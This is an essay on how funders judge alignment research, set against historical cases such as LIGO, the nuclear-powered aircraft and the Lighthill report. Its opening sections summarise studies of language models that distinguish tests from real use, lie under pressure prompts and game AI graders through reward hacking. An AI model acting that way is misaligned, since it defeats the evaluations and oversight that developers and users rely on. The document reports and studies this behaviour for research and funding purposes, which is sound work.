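# How funders should judge progress in alignment research with uncertain payoffs

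## What does a funder of alignment research have to judge?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Universities, nonprofit groups and the companies that build the leading AI models do this research, and philanthropies, governments and those same companies fund it. The payoff funders hope for is a lower chance that advanced AI does serious harm, but nobody can observe that payoff when a grant ends and someone has to decide whether to fund more work.

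### A theorem, an experiment and a test

The theorem concerns AI debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, and a human picks the winner. Proponents hope the human will only have to settle small questions, because each debater can attack the weakest part of the other's case. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives rules under which the honest side provably has a winning strategy.

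Suppose an AI called Alice has written a social-science paper and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is sound. Everyone agrees that the assumption is sound if most published papers on the subject support it, and Alice claims that two-thirds of them do. If the assumption is unsound, at most half of them do, so Alice has lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. A second AI, Bob, who draws one paper at random from Alice's two-thirds, has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a lie, so a handful of draws will probably expose Alice. If Alice had instead claimed that 50 out of 99 papers were supportive, a single false entry could overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Bob can win without doing this by showing that Alice's result depends on so small a margin.

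Alice can split each disputed claim in the same way, down to some depth *d*, where the human judges one small question. Li and colleagues measure how fragile an argument is to errors in its parts with a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. They show that Bob catches a lie in a single run with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so a lie is very unlikely to go uncaught over a few hundred runs. By comparison, checking all 99 sub-claims at every level would take 970,299 judgments. The proof applies only to arguments that can be split into pieces without becoming too sensitive to an error in any one of them. The mathematics can't establish whether the questions people will want to ask a very capable AI have that property.

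*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the activations of six language models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes from text on the way to producing each word. In all six models, the paper found a direction in these numbers that separates test prompts from ordinary use. The best detector for each model scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also tested whether pushing the activations along that direction, a technique called steering, would change the model's behaviour. In the Olmo family, whose developers publish snapshots from successive stages of training, the signal was already present in the raw model, and steering had more effect at each later stage.

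MASK, a test that Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, pairs a pressure prompt, which gives a model some reason to assert a falsehood, with a separate question about what the model believes. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) used 300 MASK items to check a method for training deception out of two models. Each model answered the pressure prompt and the belief question three times each. The majority of the belief answers counted as the model's belief, and the item counted as a lie if most of the pressure answers contradicted that belief. The method halved the rate of lies about facts when the pressure came from a persona the model had to play.

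One variant of the method also had a low lie rate on one of the models, but this was because the model's reasoning never ended in 32% of cases and about a tenth of its replies answered a question it hadn't been asked. A funder who saw only the lie rate would have counted this as progress.

### Why the payoff is hard to see

A competent reviewer can check a proof, rerun an experiment and read the transcripts behind a score. It is harder to judge whether any of these results will help make a future system safer. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, is targeting future models more powerful than any that exist now, and expects today's methods to be insufficient for them. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder (known as Open Philanthropy until 2025), gave a reason in its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, writing that most current techniques rely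 on the AI being unable to outsmart the people overseeing it. A technique can therefore work on every model tested so far and still fail on the more powerful models it was designed for.

Research on debate shows how far an encouraging result can be from its intended use. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared models trained by debate with models trained on another AI's grades. The models trained on grades learned to get good grades without giving good answers, and their accuracy collapsed. Accuracy held up under debate, though it levelled off below what training on the true answers achieves. The researchers could see this difference because their questions had known answers. People would need debate for questions without known answers, and the researchers call transfer to those questions the most critical open problem.

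Success is also hard to see because it looks like nothing happening. If a powerful system behaves well for ten years, the research may have worked, the danger may never have existed, or an unrelated safeguard may have caught the problem. Testing is of limited help because a model that can distinguish a test from real use might behave well only in the test, which is why the evaluation-awareness result matters to anyone who pays for tests. The datasets used to measure progress can also contain errors. *Did you lie?* (2026) re-examined a dataset from another benchmark, Liars' Bench, that treats a wrong answer under a harmful framing of a question as the sign of lying. An AI checker disputed the answer key for 34% of the samples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. The checker can be wrong too, but manual spot-checks of the underlying question set found a similarly high error rate.

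A funder also has to judge who deserves credit for progress. Irving and colleagues' original rules for debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes pointed out that a dishonest debater with ordinary computing power could build an argument that the opponent had no efficient way to refute. A 2024 protocol solved this for a limited class of problems, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) did so for a broader class, with a guarantee that held on average across questions. Li and colleagues, at two universities and Google DeepMind, made the guarantee hold for each question. If debate one day keeps a dangerous system honest, an AI company will have done the training, and no one will be able to say how much of the benefit to credit to whoever paid for Barnes's work.

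### Two ways to be wrong

When a grant ends, the funder decides whether to renew it by funding the same people or project again. It must decide without knowing whether the work is promising.

| | Promising: would pay off if continued | Not promising: leads nowhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | The bet stays alive | Drift, if nobody has to notice or explain |
| Stop | Premature termination | Money and people go to something else |

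Premature termination means ending support for work that would have paid off if it had continued. Drift means continuing to support work that is not progressing, with nobody required to notice or explain it. Funding a stalled project for a stated reason may waste money, but it is a deliberate decision rather than drift.

A funder who can't get better at telling good projects from bad mostly has to choose between ending more good projects and keeping more bad ones. Suppose 20 of 100 projects would pay off, and yearly reviews are correct 70% of the time. A funder who stops a project after one bad review ends 6 of the 20 good projects and keeps 24 of the 80 bad ones. A funder who waits for two bad reviews in a row ends only about 2 good projects but keeps about 41 bad ones, assuming the reviews' errors are independent. More accurate reviews would reduce both errors. If they were correct 90%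 of the time, a funder who stopped projects after one bad review would end 2 good projects and keep 8 bad ones. So a good part of a funder's problem is getting better information, which is scarce in alignment research for the reasons above. If the funder waits for more information, results may arrive too late to affect the first very powerful systems.

A funder reviewing debate in 2021 would have seen a three-year-old proposal with a known flaw and no fix, and stopping would have looked sensible. The fixes of 2024 to 2026 suggest that stopping would have been a mistake. They don't prove it, because debate has yet to make any dangerous system safe, and a sceptic could still call the whole line of work drift.

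Researchers disagree about which error the field makes more often. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Braun (2026) wrote that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition" and thanked people whose ambitious projects had not worked out. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, had probably been bad for the field overall because of what the people working on it could have done instead. But Shlegeris was glad, given what could be known beforehand, that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its ambitious theoretical work. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call offers slight evidence for Braun's view, since it listed 21 research areas and set a high bar for three of them, including "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". However, a high bar is not necessarily a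 bias, and two forum opinions do not measure how often either error occurs.

### Who pays, and for what

Funding for AI safety has grown very fast. Coefficient Giving committed 352 million dollars to AI safety work in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its largest AI safety grant so far, 160 million dollars, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate.

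Public money for alignment research in Britain comes through two bodies. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, companies and philanthropies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the project's first awards. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research, has a separate programme, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Since a change of course in May 2026, that programme has centred on tools for machine-checked proofs and their use in cybersecurity.

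AI companies fund outside researchers on a much smaller scale. OpenAI announced a contribution to the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund that several developers and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023. Thinking Machines offered support in kind in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), with up to 50,000 dollars per researcher in credits for the company's model-training service.

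| Funder | Total | What the total covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $168M in 2024, $351M in 2025, over $1B expected in 2026 | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and supporting them) |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | £27M | All partners' money together, for research on alignment and on controlling misaligned systems |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59M | A whole multi-year programme, only partly alignment research |
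| OpenAI | $7.5M (about £5.6M) | One grant, already inside the Alignment Project's £27M |
| Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | Over $10M | Companies' and philanthropies' money since late 2023, for AI safety broadly |

Adding up the column would give a meaningless number. Coefficient Giving counts commitments, which can cover several years of work: Redwood Research's recent grant of more than 70 million dollars runs over two years. ARIA appears twice, since it also backs the Alignment Project. Grantees' announcements can include money that funders also report. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) covers funding from Coefficient Giving, the foundation Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others, and each of them can list its share as its own giving. The largest gap is the companies' internal research. OpenAI describes its investment in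 alignment and safety as heavy but gave no figure when it announced its grant, so the published totals leave out what may be a very large part of the field.

Coefficient Giving calls its dollar figures "a proxy", meaning something measurable now that stands in for what one cares about. The figures reflect how many projects its staff wanted to back, but not whether the staff were right about them.

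### The life of a grant

Applicants to the Alignment Project first submitted a short expression of interest, which included a problem statement and a list of deliverables of at most 500 words each. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives five criteria for judging it: relevance, feasibility, novelty, whether anyone could act on the results, and whether the team and budget look likely to deliver. Staff shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications and helped those applicants sharpen their plans, and 60 won funding after expert review. Under the guidance, grantees are paid monthly in arrears against reports on milestones, which are results agreed in advance and due by a set date. They also submit a final report, which staff compare with the agreed outcomes.

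Coefficient Giving asks for much less paperwork. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, a staff member usually finds the grantee, investigates for one to three months and then seeks approval from senior colleagues. Some grants now move far faster. A recent $10 million grant for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety was approved 12 days after the first conversation. After making a grant, Coefficient Giving requires no written reports by default. For most grants, the investigator checks in by phone or with a form, commonly every six months. Near the end of a renewable grant, Coefficient Giving investigates again, giving more weight to what the grantee has done since the last investigation. With such light reporting, this renewal investigation is the main point at which anyone has to check whether the work has drifted.

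If a funder decides not to renew a grant, the funding can end abruptly or gradually. One-off project grants usually just end. According to *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare team often gives grantees it won't renew one more year at the same annual level to soften the transition. A team that wants a second grant may also find no call open, however good its work. UK AISI had said that applications for the Alignment Project's next round would open in the summer of 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expects to run other academic grant programmes.

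## Which speculative programmes were stopped too early, and which ran too long?

Funders have often had to decide whether to keep paying for research that had not yet produced results, and five of these decisions are well documented. The American search for gravitational waves took about forty years and succeeded. The US government spent fifteen years and a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered aircraft that never flew. Critical reports led funders to cut machine translation in the United States after 1966 and AI research in Britain after 1973, and both fields later succeeded by other methods. A US search for viruses that cause human cancer missed its main goal but produced tools that researchers later used to study cancer genes and HIV.

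### LIGO

General relativity predicts that accelerating masses send out gravitational waves, which slightly stretch space in one direction while squeezing it in another. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects these waves by splitting a laser beam between two four-kilometre arms at right angles and comparing the light that comes back. A passing wave changes the relative length of the arms by less than a thousandth of the width of a proton. LIGO has one detector in Washington State and one in Louisiana, so researchers can discard a disturbance that shows up at only one site.

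The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, began paying for early work on LIGO's technique in the 1970s. Its governing board approved construction in 1990, and according to an NSF fact sheet (2022), this was the agency's biggest investment up to then. Many astronomers objected because they doubted that the detector would detect anything and feared that it would take money from telescopes that certainly would. Inside Science, a news service of the American Institute of Physics, concludes that LIGO won the budget fight in Congress because of political momentum rather than the strength of the science. If so, LIGO's success is weak evidence that its approval process was good.

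AIP's *LIGO* (1999) reported when the observatory opened that it had cost almost $300 million to build. A grant record on Grantome shows that the California Institute of Technology received another $220 million for LIGO between 2001 and 2009. By 2022, NSF had spent a total of about $1.4 billion on LIGO.

LIGO's first instrument searched from 2002 to 2010 and detected nothing. A funder who counted discoveries would have judged those eight years a failure. But Kip Thorne, one of LIGO's founders, told The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, that the construction proposal to NSF had warned that they would probably need two generations of detectors, and that the first would detect something only if nature was "really kind".

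The researchers could also measure their progress without detecting a wave. LIGO's history of the instruments describes a detector's "range", the farthest distance at which it could pick up the merger of two neutron stars, the dense remnants of dead stars. Staff can calculate the range even on a day when no signal arrives, because they know from theory how strong the signal from such a merger would be and can measure the noise in the detector. The number of mergers within range grows with the volume of space covered, so doubling the range makes detections eight times as frequent.

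Suppose the first LIGO detector would have seen one merger every 50 years on average. It would then have had about an 85% chance of seeing none in eight years, so finding none would barely count against the project. Advanced LIGO, the second generation, was designed to be ten times as sensitive, which would let it search a thousand times the volume of space. On the same assumption, it would see an average of 20 mergers a year, and even one year without a detection would count heavily against the project. Astronomers also had indirect evidence that gravitational waves existed, because they had found a pair of neutron stars spiralling towards each other at the rate general relativity predicts if such waves are carrying off their energy.

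NSF's board approved Advanced LIGO in October 2004, before the first LIGO instrument had reached its design sensitivity (in March 2005 according to a LIGO chronology, or 2006 according to the timeline on LIGO's website). But construction didn't start until April 2008, six months after the first instrument had finished collecting a full year of data at that sensitivity. By then, the team had shown that it could build what it had promised.

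On 14 September 2015, LIGO's upgraded detectors picked up a gravitational wave from two black holes that had collided 1.3 billion years earlier. APS News' *September 2015* (2025) notes that it was lucky the detectors were already running. Luck affected the date of the first detection and the kind of object detected, but two years later LIGO also detected a merger of neutron stars, the signal it had used to measure its range. I would defend the decision to continue in 2010 even without either detection, because the range had risen as planned and was approaching a level at which theory predicted regular detections.

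### The ALPAC report on machine translation

By the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense, NSF and the CIA had funded machine translation, mostly from Russian, for about a decade, at a cost usually put at around $20 million. In April 1964, at the request of NSF's director, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise these funders. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), was only 34 pages long, but Hutchins (1996), in a history of the report, finds that some of its twenty appendices had as much impact as the main text.

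ALPAC mostly judged translation as a service the government was buying. It found no shortage of human translators. In one appendix, the psychologist John Carroll had readers rate human and machine translations for how intelligible they were and how much of the original they conveyed, and the human translations did better. According to the translation company Pangeanic, the committee also found human translation cheaper for any document that more than 20 people would read, presumably because each reader loses time on a bad translation.

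ALPAC concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". By machine translation it meant useful output without any human editing. People could instead correct the machine's drafts, but the committee admitted that it could not assess how hard or expensive that would be. So it measured unedited output well but had only weak evidence on edited output, which was closest to practical use.

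US support then shrank. Nelson (1967) found in *Science* that only a few American institutions were still working on machine translation, including the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA. According to Pangeanic, the impact has been exaggerated, since other projects also continued, including one at Wayne State University.

It is hard to show that the cuts delayed good machine translation by much. Translation systems of the time relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules. The methods that later succeeded learned from large collections of translated text, first with statistical models around 1990 and then with neural networks in the 2010s. In 1966 neither the digital text nor the computers these methods needed existed. But the older methods had some use, and by 1970 the US Air Force was using Systran, which grew out of the Georgetown work. More money might also have kept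 together researchers who would have noticed sooner when better methods became possible.

ALPAC itself recommended continued support for research on how computers could process language. I think this was right, because a funder can have good evidence that one method is failing but very little evidence about whether the problem can be solved.

### The Lighthill report on British AI

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill for a report on AI to help it decide which funding requests to support. Lighthill was a famous expert on fluid dynamics and had not worked on AI. He described his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as how the field appears "to a lay person after two months" of reading and talking to researchers, and he ran no tests. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the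 report mentions many authors but cites none of their papers. McCarthy was hardly neutral, but his complaint matters because a reader can't check a judgement against work that it doesn't identify.

Lighthill accepted that automation was useful and that computer models could help people study the brain. He was much more sceptical about work meant to connect the two, such as building general-purpose robots. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that must choose among ten actions at each step has 10 billion possible plans after ten steps and 10 billion times as many after twenty. Programs that did well on toy problems would therefore fail on real ones unless someone narrowed the search.

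The council published the *Lighthill Report* with replies from four researchers, some of whom disagreed strongly (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). British support for AI still shrank to a few universities in the following years.

The objection was largely correct about the programs of 1973. Modern systems overcame it by learning from data which possibilities are worth considering, using far more computing power than was available then. Continued British funding for the robots of that time would probably not have produced such systems much sooner.

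But the cuts also lost Britain researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, took a doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s and then left for the United States after difficulty finding funding in Britain. Ten years after Lighthill's report, the British government changed course and started the Alvey programme, which put about £350 million of public and industrial money into computing research, including AI. The case that research was stopped too early is stronger for Lighthill's report than for ALPAC's, because the council reduced support for a whole field's researchers on the basis of two months' reading, whereas ALPAC had measured what it recommended against.

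### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The US Air Force started studying nuclear-powered flight in 1946. A bomber with a reactor on board could in principle stay in the air for days and reach any target without refuelling. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was responsible for reactors, split almost all of the cost. In a 1963 review the government's auditors at GAO put the total at about $1.04 billion. By then nobody had flown an aircraft on nuclear power or even built a prototype.

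General Electric's engine heated air by passing it directly through the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney's used liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to the jet engine. The Lexington Report, a 1948 review for the AEC, found a strong probability that some version of a nuclear-powered aircraft could fly, given enough money and skilled people. It also estimated the cost at $1 billion, according to *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site where General Electric tested its reactors. The AEC then asked the Department of Defense whether such an aircraft would be worth having, and waited more than two years for an answer.

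Between 1952 and 1961 the programme went through eight objectives. It began with a flight demonstration, turned to applied research, and then tried to produce a supersonic bomber. Later it aimed for an aircraft that would stay aloft carrying missiles, and it ended as a research programme on reactors. In 1953 the National Security Council decided to eliminate the work as unnecessary, but it survived on unspent money from earlier years. By the end of 1954 the Air Force and the AEC were again calling it urgent. Meanwhile, the first flight came no closer:

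| Date of estimate | Source of estimate | Expected first flight | Years away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 1952 | Air Force | 1956 or 1957 | 4 to 5 |
| September 1955 | General Electric | Second half of 1960 | About 5 |
| July 1959 | Defense Department's research director | 1963 at the earliest | At least 4 |
| July 1960 | Joint project office | Mid-1965 | About 5 |

The estimates refer to different engines and aircraft, so they aren't a single broken promise. But someone who had listed them together would have seen that eight years of work had not brought a flight any nearer.

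The programme made real technical progress during those years. In 1954 Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran a small reactor at the temperatures a jet engine needs, and by early 1961 General Electric had started two jet engines on the ground using nuclear heat alone. But Herbert York, the Defense Department's research director, wrote in 1959 that only a very small fraction of some $900 million had gone into trying to develop the high-performance reactor a useful aircraft would need. Most had been spent on attempts to fly early, including engine machinery, buildings, and experiments on how tyres and oils withstand radiation. York thought the resulting aircraft would "just barely fly". GAO found $17 million worth of facilities that were little used or unused for their intended purpose, including an $8 million test building in Idaho used only for storage.

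GAO counted at least 14 reviews of the programme from 1955 onwards, nearly all by temporary groups that relied on short visits and briefings. One group spent a single day at each of four main contractors. Five of the groups had 28 members between them, and only one person had served on more than one group. Few reviewers could therefore compare the latest promises with earlier ones. The congressional committee on atomic energy noticed the drift, and in 1959 called the $150 million a year a "holding operation" to avoid difficult decisions. But its members wanted more money and a firm date for a flight, whereas York wanted to delay flying and work on the reactor.

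GAO concluded that a project this complex needs some stability in its goals, but declined to judge whether each change had been justified. The Air Force replied that the goals had changed because the technology and the military's needs had changed. That is a fair point, since ballistic missiles were taking over the bomber's job throughout the 1950s. But a funder can also end a project when the reason for it is disappearing.

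The Defense Department finally set up a standing review group at least a year before the programme ended. Its members had followed the programme for years, and the deputy defence secretary said their reports played an important part in the decision to cancel it.

In March 1961 President Kennedy told Congress that the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote". Ending the work would save at least another $1 billion, the cost of reaching a first experimental flight. It was right to weigh the chance of success against this remaining cost, because the billion already spent was gone whatever he decided. Supporters repeated their earlier claim that the reactor experiments were close to significant progress. Kennedy kept the research on reactors and high-temperature materials and moved it to the AEC's budget. The AEC later said that the benefits to the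 space programme were impossible to calculate. That may be true, but it doesn't help us judge whether they were worth a billion dollars.

### The Special Virus Cancer Program

In the 1950s researchers found several viruses that cause cancer in animals. They thought viruses might also cause some human cancers, and hoped vaccines could prevent them. Congress gave the US National Cancer Institute an extra $1 million for this work in 1958. The work grew into the Special Virus Cancer Program, whose staff arranged contracts with laboratories, while most academic scientists competed for grants.

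Other scientists complained that the programme was closed to them, and in 1973 the institute's advisory board asked a committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder to examine it. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* reported the findings in March 1974. In one year the programme had spent $42 million on 131 contracts, or about $320,000 each. The National Institutes of Health, the cancer institute's parent body, had spent $120 million on 2,000 virology grants, or $60,000 each. Members of the contract review groups generally held generous contracts themselves, and until June 1973 contractors often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. Renewal was almost automatic, and Zinder's committee partly blamed this for the poor quality of some of the research.

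Zinder's committee wrote that the programme "seems to have become an end in itself", because its targets had grown vague since 1964 while its budget kept rising. Yet the committee advised the institute to keep funding the research, because it thought viruses probably caused some human cancers and it valued the programme's supply of standard viruses, cells and animals, which individual grants would not have paid for. It proposed ending every existing contract within three years and letting anyone compete for the money. Outsiders would make up more than half of each review group, and staff would have to justify overruling them.

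In its reply, partly reproduced in Cancer History Project (1974), the institute stressed the advice to continue and said the basic issue was whether contracts were the best way to provide funding. The board's subcommittee decided it was too soon to judge the changes and agreed to keep watching for at least another year. John Moloney, who headed the programme, later persuaded all but one board member of the programme's value, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Needs to Move Quicker on Funding Hot New Leads, Rauscher Says*.

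Later events are the best argument for the programme. In 1976 researchers working on a chicken tumour virus discovered that its cancer-causing gene had come from a normal cell. This led to the discovery of many human oncogenes, genes that can drive cancer when they mutate or become too active. HIV is a retrovirus, and the programme had studied retroviruses intensively, so when AIDS appeared in 1981 there were already laboratories that knew how to look for one. Baker, in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, quotes James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, calling the belief that the programme had failed an "unfair public misconception". He also quotes Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious disease institute, tracing knowledge of AIDS back to earlier research on viruses and cancer.

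Carl Baker ran the cancer institute in the early 1970s and was defending his own record. The scientific connection is well established, but it doesn't show that the closed contracts were a good way to get those results. Zinder's committee had found that the contracts reached only a small fraction of the relevant scientists. An open competition with the same $42 million a year might have produced the same tools and more. The original hope was also partly right. Vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus now prevent liver and cervical cancers, though neither is the kind of virus the programme is best remembered for studying. I think the institute was right to keep funding the subject, but I agree with Zinder's criticism of how it did so.

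### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these five programmes because they ended dramatically, so funders can't use them to estimate how often patience leads to success. This is survivorship bias, the error of learning only from the cases that stayed in view. Mario Capecchi won a Nobel Prize for research that his grant reviewers had advised him to drop. His well-known story has the same problem, because people rarely hear about applicants who ignored such advice and got nowhere.

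Funding a failing project for too long also leaves more evidence than stopping one that would have worked. The failed project leaves bills, empty buildings and eventually an audit, whereas usually nobody finds out that a cancelled project would have succeeded. If Congress had refused to pay for LIGO in the early 1990s, astronomers might still be citing it as an expensive idea that the country had wisely avoided. So we would probably know of more programmes that ran too long than programmes that were stopped too early, even if stopping too early were the more common mistake.

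Hindsight also distorts these judgements, because knowing a result makes it seem more predictable than it was. Suppose a funder backs ten independent projects, each with a 10% chance of returning 30 times its cost. Each is an excellent bet, with an expected return of three times its cost. Yet there is a 35% chance that all ten fail, and a critic looking back would then find plenty of warning signs. A fair judgement has to rest on what the funder could have known when deciding.

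Surveys of many projects would help more than anecdotes, but they are rare. Inside Science describes an analysis of 30 large federal science projects by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Congress had cancelled several projects similar to LIGO after long delays and rising costs, but many of the cost overruns resulted from its own earlier decisions to underfund projects. A funder that underfunds a project and later cites its delays has partly caused them. We can't tell from the analysis how many of the cancelled projects would have succeeded.

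### What distinguished LIGO from the nuclear aircraft

Both programmes were long and expensive, had influential critics, and made technical progress before they produced useful results. Asking whether each project was overcoming the main obstacle to its payoff would have been more useful than asking whether it was making progress, because the aircraft was making progress in 1959 too.

LIGO puts improving its detectors' sensitivity ahead of long periods of observation, as NSF still explains in its 2025 budget request. If a year of upgrades doubles the detectors' range, they can survey eight times the volume of space, so the next year of observing is worth eight at the old range. The managers of the nuclear-powered aircraft programme instead spent most of their money on what they would need for an early flight, and comparatively little on a reactor good enough to make the flight worthwhile.

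LIGO's researchers had also said beforehand what would count as failure. They had predicted that the first detector might find nothing, so that result was consistent with their plan, but it would have counted heavily against them if the second detector had found nothing too. The aircraft programme kept changing its objective before anyone could judge it against the previous one. Changing a goal is sometimes sensible, but a funder who allows it should keep the old forecasts and ask why they were wrong.

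Continuity among reviewers also seems to have mattered, though the evidence is thinner. Many of the aircraft programme's reviewers had no memory of its earlier promises, while the cancer programme had reviewers who knew the work well and benefited from its contracts. A standing group that had followed the aircraft programme for years helped end it. Several of the group's members came from the offices running the project, so people who know a programme well don't always defend it.

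I would trust these signals more for catching drift than for preventing premature termination. They come from the same few cases they are meant to explain, and LIGO was unusually lucky to have a theory that predicted how strong a gravitational-wave signal should be. Neural network research in the 1970s had no agreed measure that was rising towards a known target, and few people could have said how much data or computing power the method would need. A funder who applied LIGO's standard strictly would have stopped funding neural networks, which eventually produced the greatest successes in both machine translation and AI.

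## Does patient funding produce more breakthroughs?

Economists can't tell from famous cases how often patient funding produces breakthroughs, so they have studied the question with a mathematical model, a laboratory experiment, and comparisons between scientists whose funders treated failure differently. Patient funding usually combines long grants, tolerance of early failure, and freedom to change direction, and each may have a different effect.

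### When a new method is worth trying

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a researcher who can use a known method (exploitation) or try a new one whose chance of success is uncertain (exploration). Economists call this a bandit problem. The new method looks worse at first, but a single success would make it look better than the known one.

Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds either 70% or 10% of the time, and the two rates are equally likely. Its first trial has a 40% chance of success, the average of the two.

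The result of that trial helps show whether the method is good. Of every 100 possible first trials, 35 are successes with a good method (half of 70) and 5 are successes with a bad one. After a success, the chance that the method is good is therefore 35/40, or 87.5%, and its chance of succeeding next time is 0.875 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 62.5%. After a failure, the chance that it is good falls to 15/60, or 25%, and its chance of succeeding next time is also 25%. So the researcher should continue after a success and return to the known method after a failure.

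Over two rounds, this plan yields an expected 0.40 + (0.40 × 0.625) + (0.60 × 0.50) = 0.95 successes. Using the known method twice yields 1.00, so exploring isn't worth it. With more rounds, the researcher has longer to use what the first trial revealed:

| Rounds | Known method throughout | New method first, switching if the evidence turns against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
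| 4 | 2.00 | About 2.06 |

A new method that succeeds once and then fails is still worth another try, because it has a 52% chance of succeeding next time. But trying the new method is worthwhile only because the researcher can give it up. Someone who stuck with it for all four rounds would expect only 1.60 successes. The model is therefore a reason to be patient with a researcher whose first idea fails, but not to continue with that idea.

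Exploring is worth more when other people can use the result. Suppose three teams work for two rounds, one team tries the new method first, and all three use whichever method the evidence favors in the second round. They can expect 3.05 successes in total, compared with 3.00 if nobody explores. Published research is available to far more than three teams, so a funder who cares about a whole field should accept more early failures than any one researcher would choose.

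### Why researchers play safe

Manso then assumes that the funder sees only the results, not the method the researcher used. Paying for success in the first round would encourage the known method, which succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 40% for the new one. The best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing for an early success unless another follows. It pays for success in the second round, including success after an early failure, and in some cases it also pays for the early failure.

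The example shows why paying for early failure can make sense. Two successes in a row happen 25% of the time under either method, so they don't help the funder work out which one the researcher tried. A first-round failure has a 60% chance under the new method and 50% under the known one, so it is slight evidence that the researcher tried the new one. Paying for failure also attracts people who do no work, so the funder has to combine it with a reward for later success. Paying for failure is necessary only if the new method takes enough extra effort to put researchers off.

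The funder also has to commit to these terms in advance. If each round has a separate contract, paying for success encourages the researcher to use the known method, and paying for failure encourages them to do nothing, so sometimes no series of short contracts can induce them to explore. Threatening to end support discourages idleness but also makes the known method more attractive. Feedback is essential, because a researcher who doesn't know whether the first trial worked can't decide whether to switch methods. Patient funders can therefore give frequent, well-informed criticism, as long as they don't end the grant because of early bad results.

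Telling people they may fail isn't enough if they don't believe it. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches. Its target failure rate was 30%, but only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

Ederer and Manso (2011), in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in a laboratory by having subjects look for a good strategy for running a lemonade stand. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of the subjects whose contract tolerated early failure and rewarded later success ended at the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid for performance throughout. This is good evidence that payment rules affect how much people explore. But lemonade sellers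 learn quickly whether a location is good, and few researchers get such clear feedback.

### The Howard Hughes study

The best-known evidence from real science concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds biomedical scientists rather than specific projects. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It describes NIH grants as having short review cycles, predefined deliverables and renewal rules that penalize failure.

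During the period Azoulay and colleagues studied, HHMI appointed investigators for five years at a time. At each review, investigators submitted the five papers they considered most important, so they gained little by publishing many minor ones. Investigators thought the first review was lenient and mainly a check that they had started new and uncertain projects. Azoulay and colleagues confirmed that the second review depended much more on performance. Investigators who failed a review received two more years of reduced funding while they looked for other support. According to the blog Nintil, more than 80% won renewal, and the median investigator kept HHMI support for 16 years.

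The study compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Because HHMI's appointees already had stronger records, the researchers adjusted the comparison. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from facts such as career age, earlier NIH funding and important papers published independently of a mentor, then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the appointees.

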